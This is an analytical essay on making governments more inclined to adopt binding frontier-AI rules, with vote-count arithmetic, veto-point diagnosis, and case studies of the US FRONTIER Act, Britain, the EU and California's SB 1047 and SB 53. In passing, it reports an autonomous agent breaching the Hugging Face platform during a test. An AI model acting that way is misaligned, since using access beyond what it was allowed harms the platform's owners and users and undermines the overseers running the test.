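# How to make governments more inclined to regulate frontier AI, and how to tell whether it worked

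## What it means to make a government more inclined to regulate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Lawmakers usually define the frontier by size or cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defined it as the models that take more computing power to train than any before them, then about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training at that scale is so expensive that governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, by Belfield's estimate.

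Binding rules have legal force. Belfield sorted the requirements that governments had begun to place on frontier developers into four groups: notifying the government before a very large training run, describing how they protect the model from theft, reporting big data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and sharing safety test results. He thought each could become stricter over time, so that a duty to notify might become a duty to get approval first.

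Some advocacy groups, funders and researchers are trying to raise governments' inclination to regulate, which is how likely a public body is to adopt binding rules on frontier AI when it has the chance. An intervention is anything they do to change what a government does, such as a fellowship, a briefing campaign or election spending. Many chances to adopt rules come in a policy window, a short period, often after an event, when a measure that opponents had blocked can pass.

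Inclination is a probability, so nobody can observe it directly. If a parliament has a 20% chance of passing a frontier AI law and a campaign raises that to 25%, the campaign will still look like a failure three times in four. When the law does pass, it would have passed anyway four times in five, assuming the campaign never blocks a law that would otherwise have passed. A funder wants to know the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. In this example, that effect averages five percentage points.

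Counting friendly votes does not show whether an organisation made legislators more inclined to regulate. In November 2026 a cross-party group in the US House of Representatives launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If an organisation briefs those members and later counts their votes for AI rules, the tally will look impressive, largely because the members had joined a caucus on AI safety before the briefing. This is a selection effect, in which an organisation appears to have influenced people who were already more favourable. The cleanest remedy is a field experiment, in which researchers randomly choose which officials or voters to approach and then compare them with the rest.

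### Three goals that are easy to confuse with this one

Regulatory capacity is the staff, skill, money and legal powers a public body has to write and enforce rules, whether or not it wants to use them. The EU has more inclination than capacity. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days before those powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Further persuasion would do little there compared with hiring more engineers. Britain has been building capacity ahead of any law. In October 2026, its government pledged another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models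 before release, but the funding places no legal duty on developers (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

Improving the content of rules is also different from making a government more inclined to regulate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills before the US Congress in December 2026. The sponsors disagreed over whether government staff or independent organisations should test the models. Persuading a sponsor to switch from one arrangement to the other may improve the bill without making it more likely to pass.

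Sometimes, though, a bill's content decides how legislators vote. Preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, is the obvious American example. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling on what states may do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He favours floor preemption, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal standard.

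The remaining goal is to persuade companies to restrain themselves. In September 2026 six technology chief executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety audits. It is hard to say whether such promises make a law more likely, because a legislator could take them as a reason to wait or as proof that the industry can tolerate such a law.

### Naming the official

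An intervention aims at inclination if we can name the official whose decision it would change and explain why the decision would change. The official can be a small group, such as the undecided members of a committee, but they must actually make the decision, and the intervention must supply the reason for the change. An intervention that fails this test may still be worth funding for another purpose.

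A fellowship that puts a machine-learning researcher in a legislator's office counts as making a government more inclined to regulate if the legislator will vote on a frontier AI bill in committee, is undecided, and has no staff who can tell her whether the bill's safety tests would work. The same fellowship in the Commission's evaluation unit doesn't count, because the Commission already has its law. The researcher would add capacity there, which may well be the better use of her time.

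A safety-testing institute's ordinary work does not meet this standard, for the same reason. Its supporters can still argue that the results will reach and persuade a minister, such as Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". To meet the standard, the supporters would have to describe a test result that would convince him a law had become necessary, and show that he, rather than the Prime Minister, decides whether to legislate.

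Most technical papers don't make a government more inclined to regulate. Belfield's paper describes in detail how a regime could work for any government that wants one, so it bears on what the regulation would contain rather than whether the government regulates. A technical paper does make a government more inclined to regulate when an official has given a specific technical doubt as the reason for holding back, and the paper resolves it.

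An election campaign passes this test most easily, because electing a different person can change the decision. But its effect is easy to overrate. Much of the money goes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. If both candidates in a district already favour regulation, a super PAC that spends heavily there changes no decision on AI, whoever wins.

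Making a particular government more inclined to regulate frontier AI is what funders call an intermediate goal. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defined this as a goal more specific and actionable than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less so than a single intervention. The think tank's example from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

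In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent its survey to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, the branch of the field most concerned with humanity's long-run future, and 107 replied. Among other things, it asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 candidate goals. The answers would be one community's opinions about what deserves money, which fall short of evidence about what works. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and one of the researchers behind it later commented that events since then had opened policy windows and that its omissions might now look odd. Rethink Priorities gives the results only to people who request access.

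### Five routes to a changed decision

The "why" in the test can take five forms.

One way to make a government more inclined to regulate is to draw officials' attention to the issue, because they have little time and a measure that nobody raises does not reach a vote. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Two days later Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill to let the government order dangerous systems shut down. They had presumably done some of the thinking before the disclosure, but haste may still have left a gap. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, and this breach began inside a test.

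An official may pay attention to AI and still think the danger is remote, so changing beliefs about the risk is a separate task. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British policy, cites a House of Lords committee's 2018 conclusion that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". By 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was preparing to tell a parliamentary committee that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected" and brought "huge risks", according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). This large change of view has not yet produced a frontier AI law.

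A government may lack confidence that a rule would work. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the British government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Such doubts have at least partial technical answers. For example, regulators would like to single out models by what they can do, but often learn that only after training. Belfield therefore defends computing power as a stand-in that they can measure in advance. He concedes that the case weakens if better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less computing power.

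A government's inclination to regulate also depends on political incentive, meaning what officials stand to gain or lose in votes, money or standing. One part of this is salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters or officials, as distinct from which side they take. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that in one exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Salience was high, but the poll question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no view on testing models before release.

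The last route is to change who decides, which doesn't require persuading anyone in office. The same elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Authority over decisions can also move within a legislature. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions.

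A way of influencing a government is worth pursuing only if it addresses the binding constraint, the obstacle that would still stop regulation if every other obstacle disappeared. Often this is a veto point, a person or body that can block a measure alone. If the head of government refuses to regulate, winning over another backbencher achieves very little.

### Why people want binding rules, and why others do not

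Supporters of regulation point out that several heads of AI companies have publicly said their technology could end in catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares continuing anyway to playing Russian roulette. Supporters doubt that firms racing one another will slow down on their own, and they cite breaches such as the one at Hugging Face. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, argues in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that oversight gets harder as the models grow more powerful, which is a reason not to wait. When developers had no duty to report new models, governments tended to learn of them only when they were announced. Belfield argues that the burden would be light because it would fall on a few very rich companies that each train a frontier model once or twice a year.

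Opponents reply that regulation has definite drawbacks and uncertain benefits. Trump regards the industry as vital to global competition and to the American stock market, and Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones in the summer of 2026. Tam acknowledges in *United States*, while describing the new state requirements, that the likelihood and timing of the gravest harms remain uncertain. A legislature acting now may therefore write detailed duties for the wrong danger. British ministers long held that the state should regulate uses of AI through existing regulators and not regulate the technology itself. Some opponents also fear regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the interests of the companies regulated. Large developers can afford compliance lawyers and help draft the rules, and smaller rivals cannot. Belfield answers that no start-up could pay for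 a frontier training run anyway, but this holds only while training stays so expensive.

### Four governments in December 2026

The EU has binding rules and has begun to enforce them. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. But the EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

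China already has strict content controls and a licensing regime. In October its government proposed restricting exports of the most advanced Chinese models, including those that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on data it deems important, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The commerce ministry gave keeping AI under human control as one reason. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) stresses another reason, which is leverage over other countries. Beijing has lately used the same export list for that purpose. A planning official said in November that his agency was speeding up legislation to cover the whole life cycle of AI models, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*.

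Britain's position is less settled. Labour promised to legislate on frontier development before it won the 2024 election, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. In October 2026, ministers said they would consider reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses through the regime around a cybersecurity bill. Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough.

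The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments, while California has a frontier AI law in force and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, still without a consensus on what a final bill should contain. Any bill they pass will go to a president who has objected to anything that might slow the industry.

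## Finding whose consent is needed and what holds them back

The search for the binding constraint starts with a single decision. "Congress should take AI seriously" won't do, because nobody ever votes on it. Whether Congress will enact a law like the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on frontier AI, by the end of 2028 is a decision, and anyone can list the people who could stop it. The procedure has four steps:

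1. Name the decision, the public body that makes it and the date by which it has to act.
2. List the veto points in the order the measure reaches them. Include people who can stop it by doing nothing, such as a committee chair who never schedules a hearing.
3. Count how many more people must agree at each veto point. Often the answer is one.
4. Ask which route is blocked for those people: attention, belief in the risk, confidence in the rule or political incentive. If nobody can unblock it in time, the fifth route is to change who decides.

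For a US federal law to pass, the House committees in charge of the subject must release the bill, the Speaker must give it time on the floor, and a majority of the House must vote for it. In the Senate, a committee and the majority leader have similar control, and most bills also need 60 votes to end debate. The president must then sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override his veto.

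### The federal vote count

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. According to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), three House races were still undecided in late November, one in Minnesota and two in Louisiana that were going to December runoffs.

| Stage | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans still needed |
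|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The override figures assume that every member votes. If Democrats win all three open House seats, the number of Republican votes needed for a House override falls from 31 to 28. The whole table also assumes that no Democrat defects. Defections matter little for House passage, because the party can lose 41 members and still win, but they matter a great deal everywhere else. In the Senate, supporters need one more Republican for each Democrat who votes no.

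A simple majority of senators could abolish the 60-vote rule, but the president could still veto the bill. So supporters of a frontier AI law need four Republican senators and the president, or 42 Republicans across the two chambers willing to override his veto. That is about one in six House Republicans and one in four Senate Republicans.

Some Republicans might vote to override a veto. Three of the six original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were Republicans: Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin. In the Senate, Josh Hawley spent September pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told the Associated Press he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk"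 (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). None of them has promised to override a veto, which is a much bigger step than sponsoring a bill the president might sign.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

How many Republicans will agree depends partly on what they are voting for, and the FRONTIER Act has already changed twice.

It began on 4 June 2026 as part of a 269-page discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would mainly require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*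 (2026) adds that licensed independent auditors would check compliance every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests models voluntarily, a basis in law and $300 million over three years.

In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate how developers build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. This preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes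 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the trade unions' federation, also criticized the draft, while two technology trade groups supported it. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' own commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

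On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size. These duties include model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. Crowell & Moring point out that the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Section 9(b) still barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

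After the election Trahan changed that section. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would switch to floor preemption, expand incident reporting, and make developers disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

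His reluctance is understandable. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published when he introduced the bill, presented a uniform national standard as one of the bill's main purposes, to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The argument has some force, since a company that trains one model for the whole country may face several incompatible sets of audits. The industry's estimate of the patchwork's cost is weaker. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he assumes would follow.

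So the clause that brings in Republicans drives away Democrats. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which suggests that Trump might sign a bill that overrode state laws and asked little of developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closer to that than the November one does. But Lieu has said he would reject a federal ceiling, and a Democratic Speaker is unlikely to give floor time to a bill that much of the party dislikes. The July version would probably stall with the Democratic leadership and the November version with the president, so any diagnosis of what holds the Act back has to specify the version.

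Most of the rival bills would go further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until the government set up a federal agency to protect the public from it. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Lieu's kill-switch bill is narrower, and Senator Mark Warner proposes a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. As early as June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described the party as split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation. A sweeping bill may energise supporters, but it's hard to see how it would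 get 60 Senate votes, let alone 67.

### Why jurisdiction is an obstacle

Legislators can agree that AI needs rules and still fight over which committee should write them. AI touches research funding, cybersecurity, schools, jobs and consumer protection, and each of these already belongs to a committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that if Obernolte and Trahan had filed their June draft as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it up to avoid this. Eleven bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte, who led the majority party's policy committee, called the process "frustratingly slow".

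The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee also has a claim to jurisdiction over parts of it. In September, LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no action after that referral, which took place the day the bill was introduced. The bill expires with the current Congress, so unless both chambers pass it in December, its sponsors must reintroduce it after 3 January, when the committees will have new chairs. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in line to lead the Science Committee, named AI, quantum technology and fusion as her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

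Several Democrats want a new panel to overcome this. In September, Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján had called for a bipartisan Senate select committee, which is a special committee set up for one subject. In a letter of 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, proposed a similar idea to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen backed a joint committee, which would draw members from both chambers. Schumer took no position, and on 1 December his colleagues re-elected him.

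The people who would have to share jurisdiction were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, said he wanted to see the specifics. Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health, education and labour, didn't endorse the idea either, although his own bill would stop advanced AI development. Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel, and some of his incoming chairs then lobbied against one.

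Sanders is almost certainly concerned about AI already. Political incentives are more likely to hold a committee chair back, because a chair who gives up a subject loses influence over it, the credit for any law and a reason for donors and reporters to call. An offer to let existing chairs sit on the new panel might reduce those losses, while a briefing on catastrophic risk wouldn't.

It's also unclear whether a new panel would speed anything up. Hickenlooper wrote that his would "complement" the existing committees. If those committees keep their power over bills, the panel can hold hearings and draw attention, but a bill still has to pass through all of them. If the panel gets power over bills too, it becomes one more place where a bill can be blocked. It would remove an obstacle only if it could send a bill to the floor on its own, and existing chairs have the most reason to resist that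 version.

Schumer's record suggests that a Senate leader's attention isn't enough to get AI bills passed. As majority leader in 2023, he organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data then failed to become law despite support from both parties, according to Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They partly blame the secrecy, which left the press and public with little idea of what senators were considering. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the closed meetings at the time, so they are not neutral judges. The record doesn't establish which explanation is right.

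### What counts as evidence

Recorded votes are the best guide to what legislators will do, but there are almost none on frontier AI. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said in September that he hadn't seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor yet". It is easy to read too much into votes on related subjects. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws shows that senators disliked the moratorium, but it is weak evidence of whether they want federal rules. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and electricity costs, including those of data centres. That margin would be enough to override a veto, but Republicans who want to protect households from higher electricity bills may not support audits of AI models.

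Public statements are common and easy to make. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what legislators have said about the technology investigations they plan, and is a useful record of who is paying attention. But a committee with subpoena power can investigate on its own, while a law needs 60 senators, so a long list of promised investigations is weak evidence that the votes for a law exist. A statement is more informative when the speaker risks something by making it. Hickenlooper withheld his endorsement in the leadership race while he asked both candidates for their AI plans, which risked annoying the likely winner.

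Sponsoring a bill is a stronger commitment than making a statement but a weaker one than voting. It commits a legislator to a particular text, so the legislator's support has to be checked again whenever the text changes. For example, the Republicans who sponsored the July bill did not agree to the November rewrite by doing so.

Committee calendars show where a bill has stopped but seldom show why. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. If a majority-party sponsor names dates like these and they go by without a hearing, there is reason to suspect that the chair or the party leadership is holding up the bill. The chair may oppose it or simply have a full schedule.

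To find out what is holding a legislator back, someone has to ask. Legislative staff will often say in private what their employer won't say in public, and a good question is what would have to change for the member to vote yes. Staff also give polite answers, so it helps to ask a colleague's office the same question and see whether the two accounts match. Another check is to supply whatever the member says is missing. Suppose a senator objects that nobody knows how to audit a frontier model, and an expert then shows her a workable method. If she supports the bill, doubt about the rule was holding her back. If she finds a new objection the following week, it probably wasn't, and the real reason is more likely to be concern about the president, a donor or a primary opponent.

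### When several people can each say no

More than one obstacle may be enough to block regulation. If a committee chair and the president would both refuse, an intervention that wins over only the chair won't get regulation passed, though it can still have been worth doing.

Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of getting out of committee, then a 50% chance of winning 60 votes in the Senate, then a 10% chance of getting the president's signature. If each probability assumes the bill has passed the earlier steps, its chance of becoming law is 2.5%. Raising the committee probability by ten points, to 60%, raises that to 3%, while raising the probability of a signature by ten points, to 20%, doubles it to 5%. A ten-point gain therefore helps most at the least likely step, but the effort it takes usually differs from step to step. An advocacy group may be able to meet a committee chair but have no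 way of reaching the president, in which case working on the chair is the better choice despite the smaller gain.

Timing also matters, because a bill must pass the committees and both chambers before it reaches Trump, and a new president takes office in January 2029. Someone who thinks Trump will never sign might reasonably spend 2027 and 2028 settling the text and the jurisdiction, so that a bill is ready for his successor. But that changes the decision in the first step of the diagnosis, since the deadline is no longer the end of 2028.

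### Britain, where the government controls the timetable

In Britain, by contrast, a government bill depends on the consent of the Prime Minister, the responsible minister and any senior colleagues who could stop it in private, such as the Chancellor. On most days the government decides what the House of Commons debates, and it normally has a majority to pass what it proposes. The House of Lords can delay an ordinary bill but can't block it for good.

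Labour promised an AI bill before the 2024 election, but ministers never introduced it, so Parliament never voted on it. Ritchie and colleagues describe a long run of similar decisions inside government, none of which depended on a close vote in Parliament. Theresa May's ministers called their approach to AI "agile" and Boris Johnson's called theirs "pro-innovation", but both left AI to existing regulators. In 2021 the government listed the drawbacks of this approach, including contradictory rules in different sectors, and promised to consider alternatives in a white paper. The next year it proposed more coordination among the same regulators.

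A campaign for backbench support, such as the one the advocacy group ControlAI has run among MPs and peers, may therefore not address the main obstacle. A backbencher can introduce a bill, but it rarely becomes law unless ministers give it parliamentary time. Two hundred supportive MPs don't change that unless their support alters what the Prime Minister expects to gain or lose. That could happen if enough of them were prepared to amend a government bill against his wishes, or if he feared for his own position. Campaigners who rely on such pressure should be able to say how many government MPs would rebel, and on which vote.

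The work needed depends on what is holding a government back. Andy Burnham already accepts that the risks are huge, so more evidence of danger would add little. His government has had trouble agreeing how far rules should go, and Ritchie and colleagues describe an older tension between limiting the risks and using AI for economic growth. This suggests that the obstacles are doubts about the rules themselves and political incentives. A short draft bill, with a credible estimate of its cost to British companies, would address both more directly than another open letter.

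### What a wrong diagnosis costs

More public support may not move the person who is blocking a bill. Organisations are most often tempted to build it anyway, because they can measure it and it nearly always looks relevant. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. If a campaign raised the 65% to 70%, a chair who is holding up the bill because she wants her own committee to write it could agree with all of those people and still hold it up. Public opinion would pressure her only if voters in her district blamed her for the delay, and very few voters know which committee has the bill.

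After the election, more than 50 advocacy groups addressed the obstacle more directly. They sent Schumer and Jeffries a letter asking them to keep allies of the big technology companies from chairing the relevant committees, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. The letter asked two specific people for a specific decision while it was still open. It may not have worked, since Democrats usually weigh seniority heavily when choosing chairs, and the groups' conditions could rule out an otherwise appealing candidate. One condition was that chairs refuse any preemption of stronger state laws. Trahan's July bill would have failed that condition, and her November rewrite seems designed to meet it.

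A correct diagnosis of what is blocking regulation can also go out of date. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 107 House Democrats, about half the party's members, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson controlled the floor, so another hundred signatures would have changed nothing. The one way around him was a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 members sign, and the whole Democratic caucus would have fallen about four short. Four Republicans willing to sign would therefore have mattered more than all the remaining Democrats. In January a Democrat becomes Speaker, which removes that obstacle but leaves the president's veto.

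## Starting with states when the national government does not act

A campaign that is stuck in Washington can move to a state with fewer veto points and still reach the same companies. The president cannot veto a state law. In California, a frontier AI bill needs approval from the relevant committees, a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature, and Democrats control the committees, both chambers and the governorship. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and a developer that wants customers nationwide can hardly avoid New York.

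State laws bind companies even when Congress does not act, and some people want them for that reason alone. They can also make the national government more inclined to regulate, in three ways. A state law can show skeptical officials that a rule is workable. It can give companies a reason to ask Congress for one national standard, so they don't have to follow several. And working on it can train state legislators who later move up to Congress.

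### How California got from a veto to a law

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch off any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

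OpenAI was among the opponents of California's SB 1047, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), called AI safety rules "critical" but said this bill would have stifled innovation. The Assembly passed it anyway, by 41 votes to 9 according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

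In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress didn't. But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a system in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

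Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to study the question. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections (KQED, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*). Three weeks later, Wiener announced that he was expanding another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

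SB 53 places its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. The law also protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties and starts work on a public computing cluster called CalCompute (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025).

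To advance SB 53, Wiener gave up liability for harm, the shutdown requirement and the Board of Frontier Models. Some of the industry became more supportive. Anthropic, which had only cautiously supported SB 1047, was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, and Meta called it a positive step. CalChamber and two technology business groups still opposed it, and some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a late campaign against it, as GovTech reported.

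In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) credited the experts' report, which he called a "roadmap", and mentioned the lack of federal standards. This may not be the whole explanation, because he had complained in 2024 about thresholds based on cost and computing power, yet SB 53 also uses a computing threshold. Either the report persuaded him that such thresholds were acceptable, or they had never been his main objection and he signed because fewer companies were fighting the bill. The difference matters to a campaign elsewhere that has to choose between recruiting experts the governor trusts and dropping liability provisions. California did both at once, so its experience doesn't show which one mattered more.

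Newsom went further in 2026. On 9 September he signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Bauer-Kahan's argument was that the industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. That headline overstates the laws. As Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains, neither law makes a developer get an audit:

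- AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and from 2029 nobody may carry out an audit under California's AI laws without registering.
- SB 813 lets the state certify expert auditors. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, which gives companies a modest reason to get one.

Nine days later Newsom ordered his officials to speed up both laws. He also asked for expert advice on placing auditors inside frontier companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required a way to shut models down. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what to do with the advice.

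### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later lost a race for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul offered to sign it only after a complete rewrite, and her proposed text copied SB 53 almost word for word. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the sponsors then gave up a ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on computing spending, which would have covered more Chinese developers and well-funded companies with little revenue. In return, they kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and won a new oversight office.

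The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the duties. Large developers must publish a safety plan and, every three months, send the new office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, though a model card with the same information is enough. The office can write further rules, and this power may prove more valuable than any single duty in the act.

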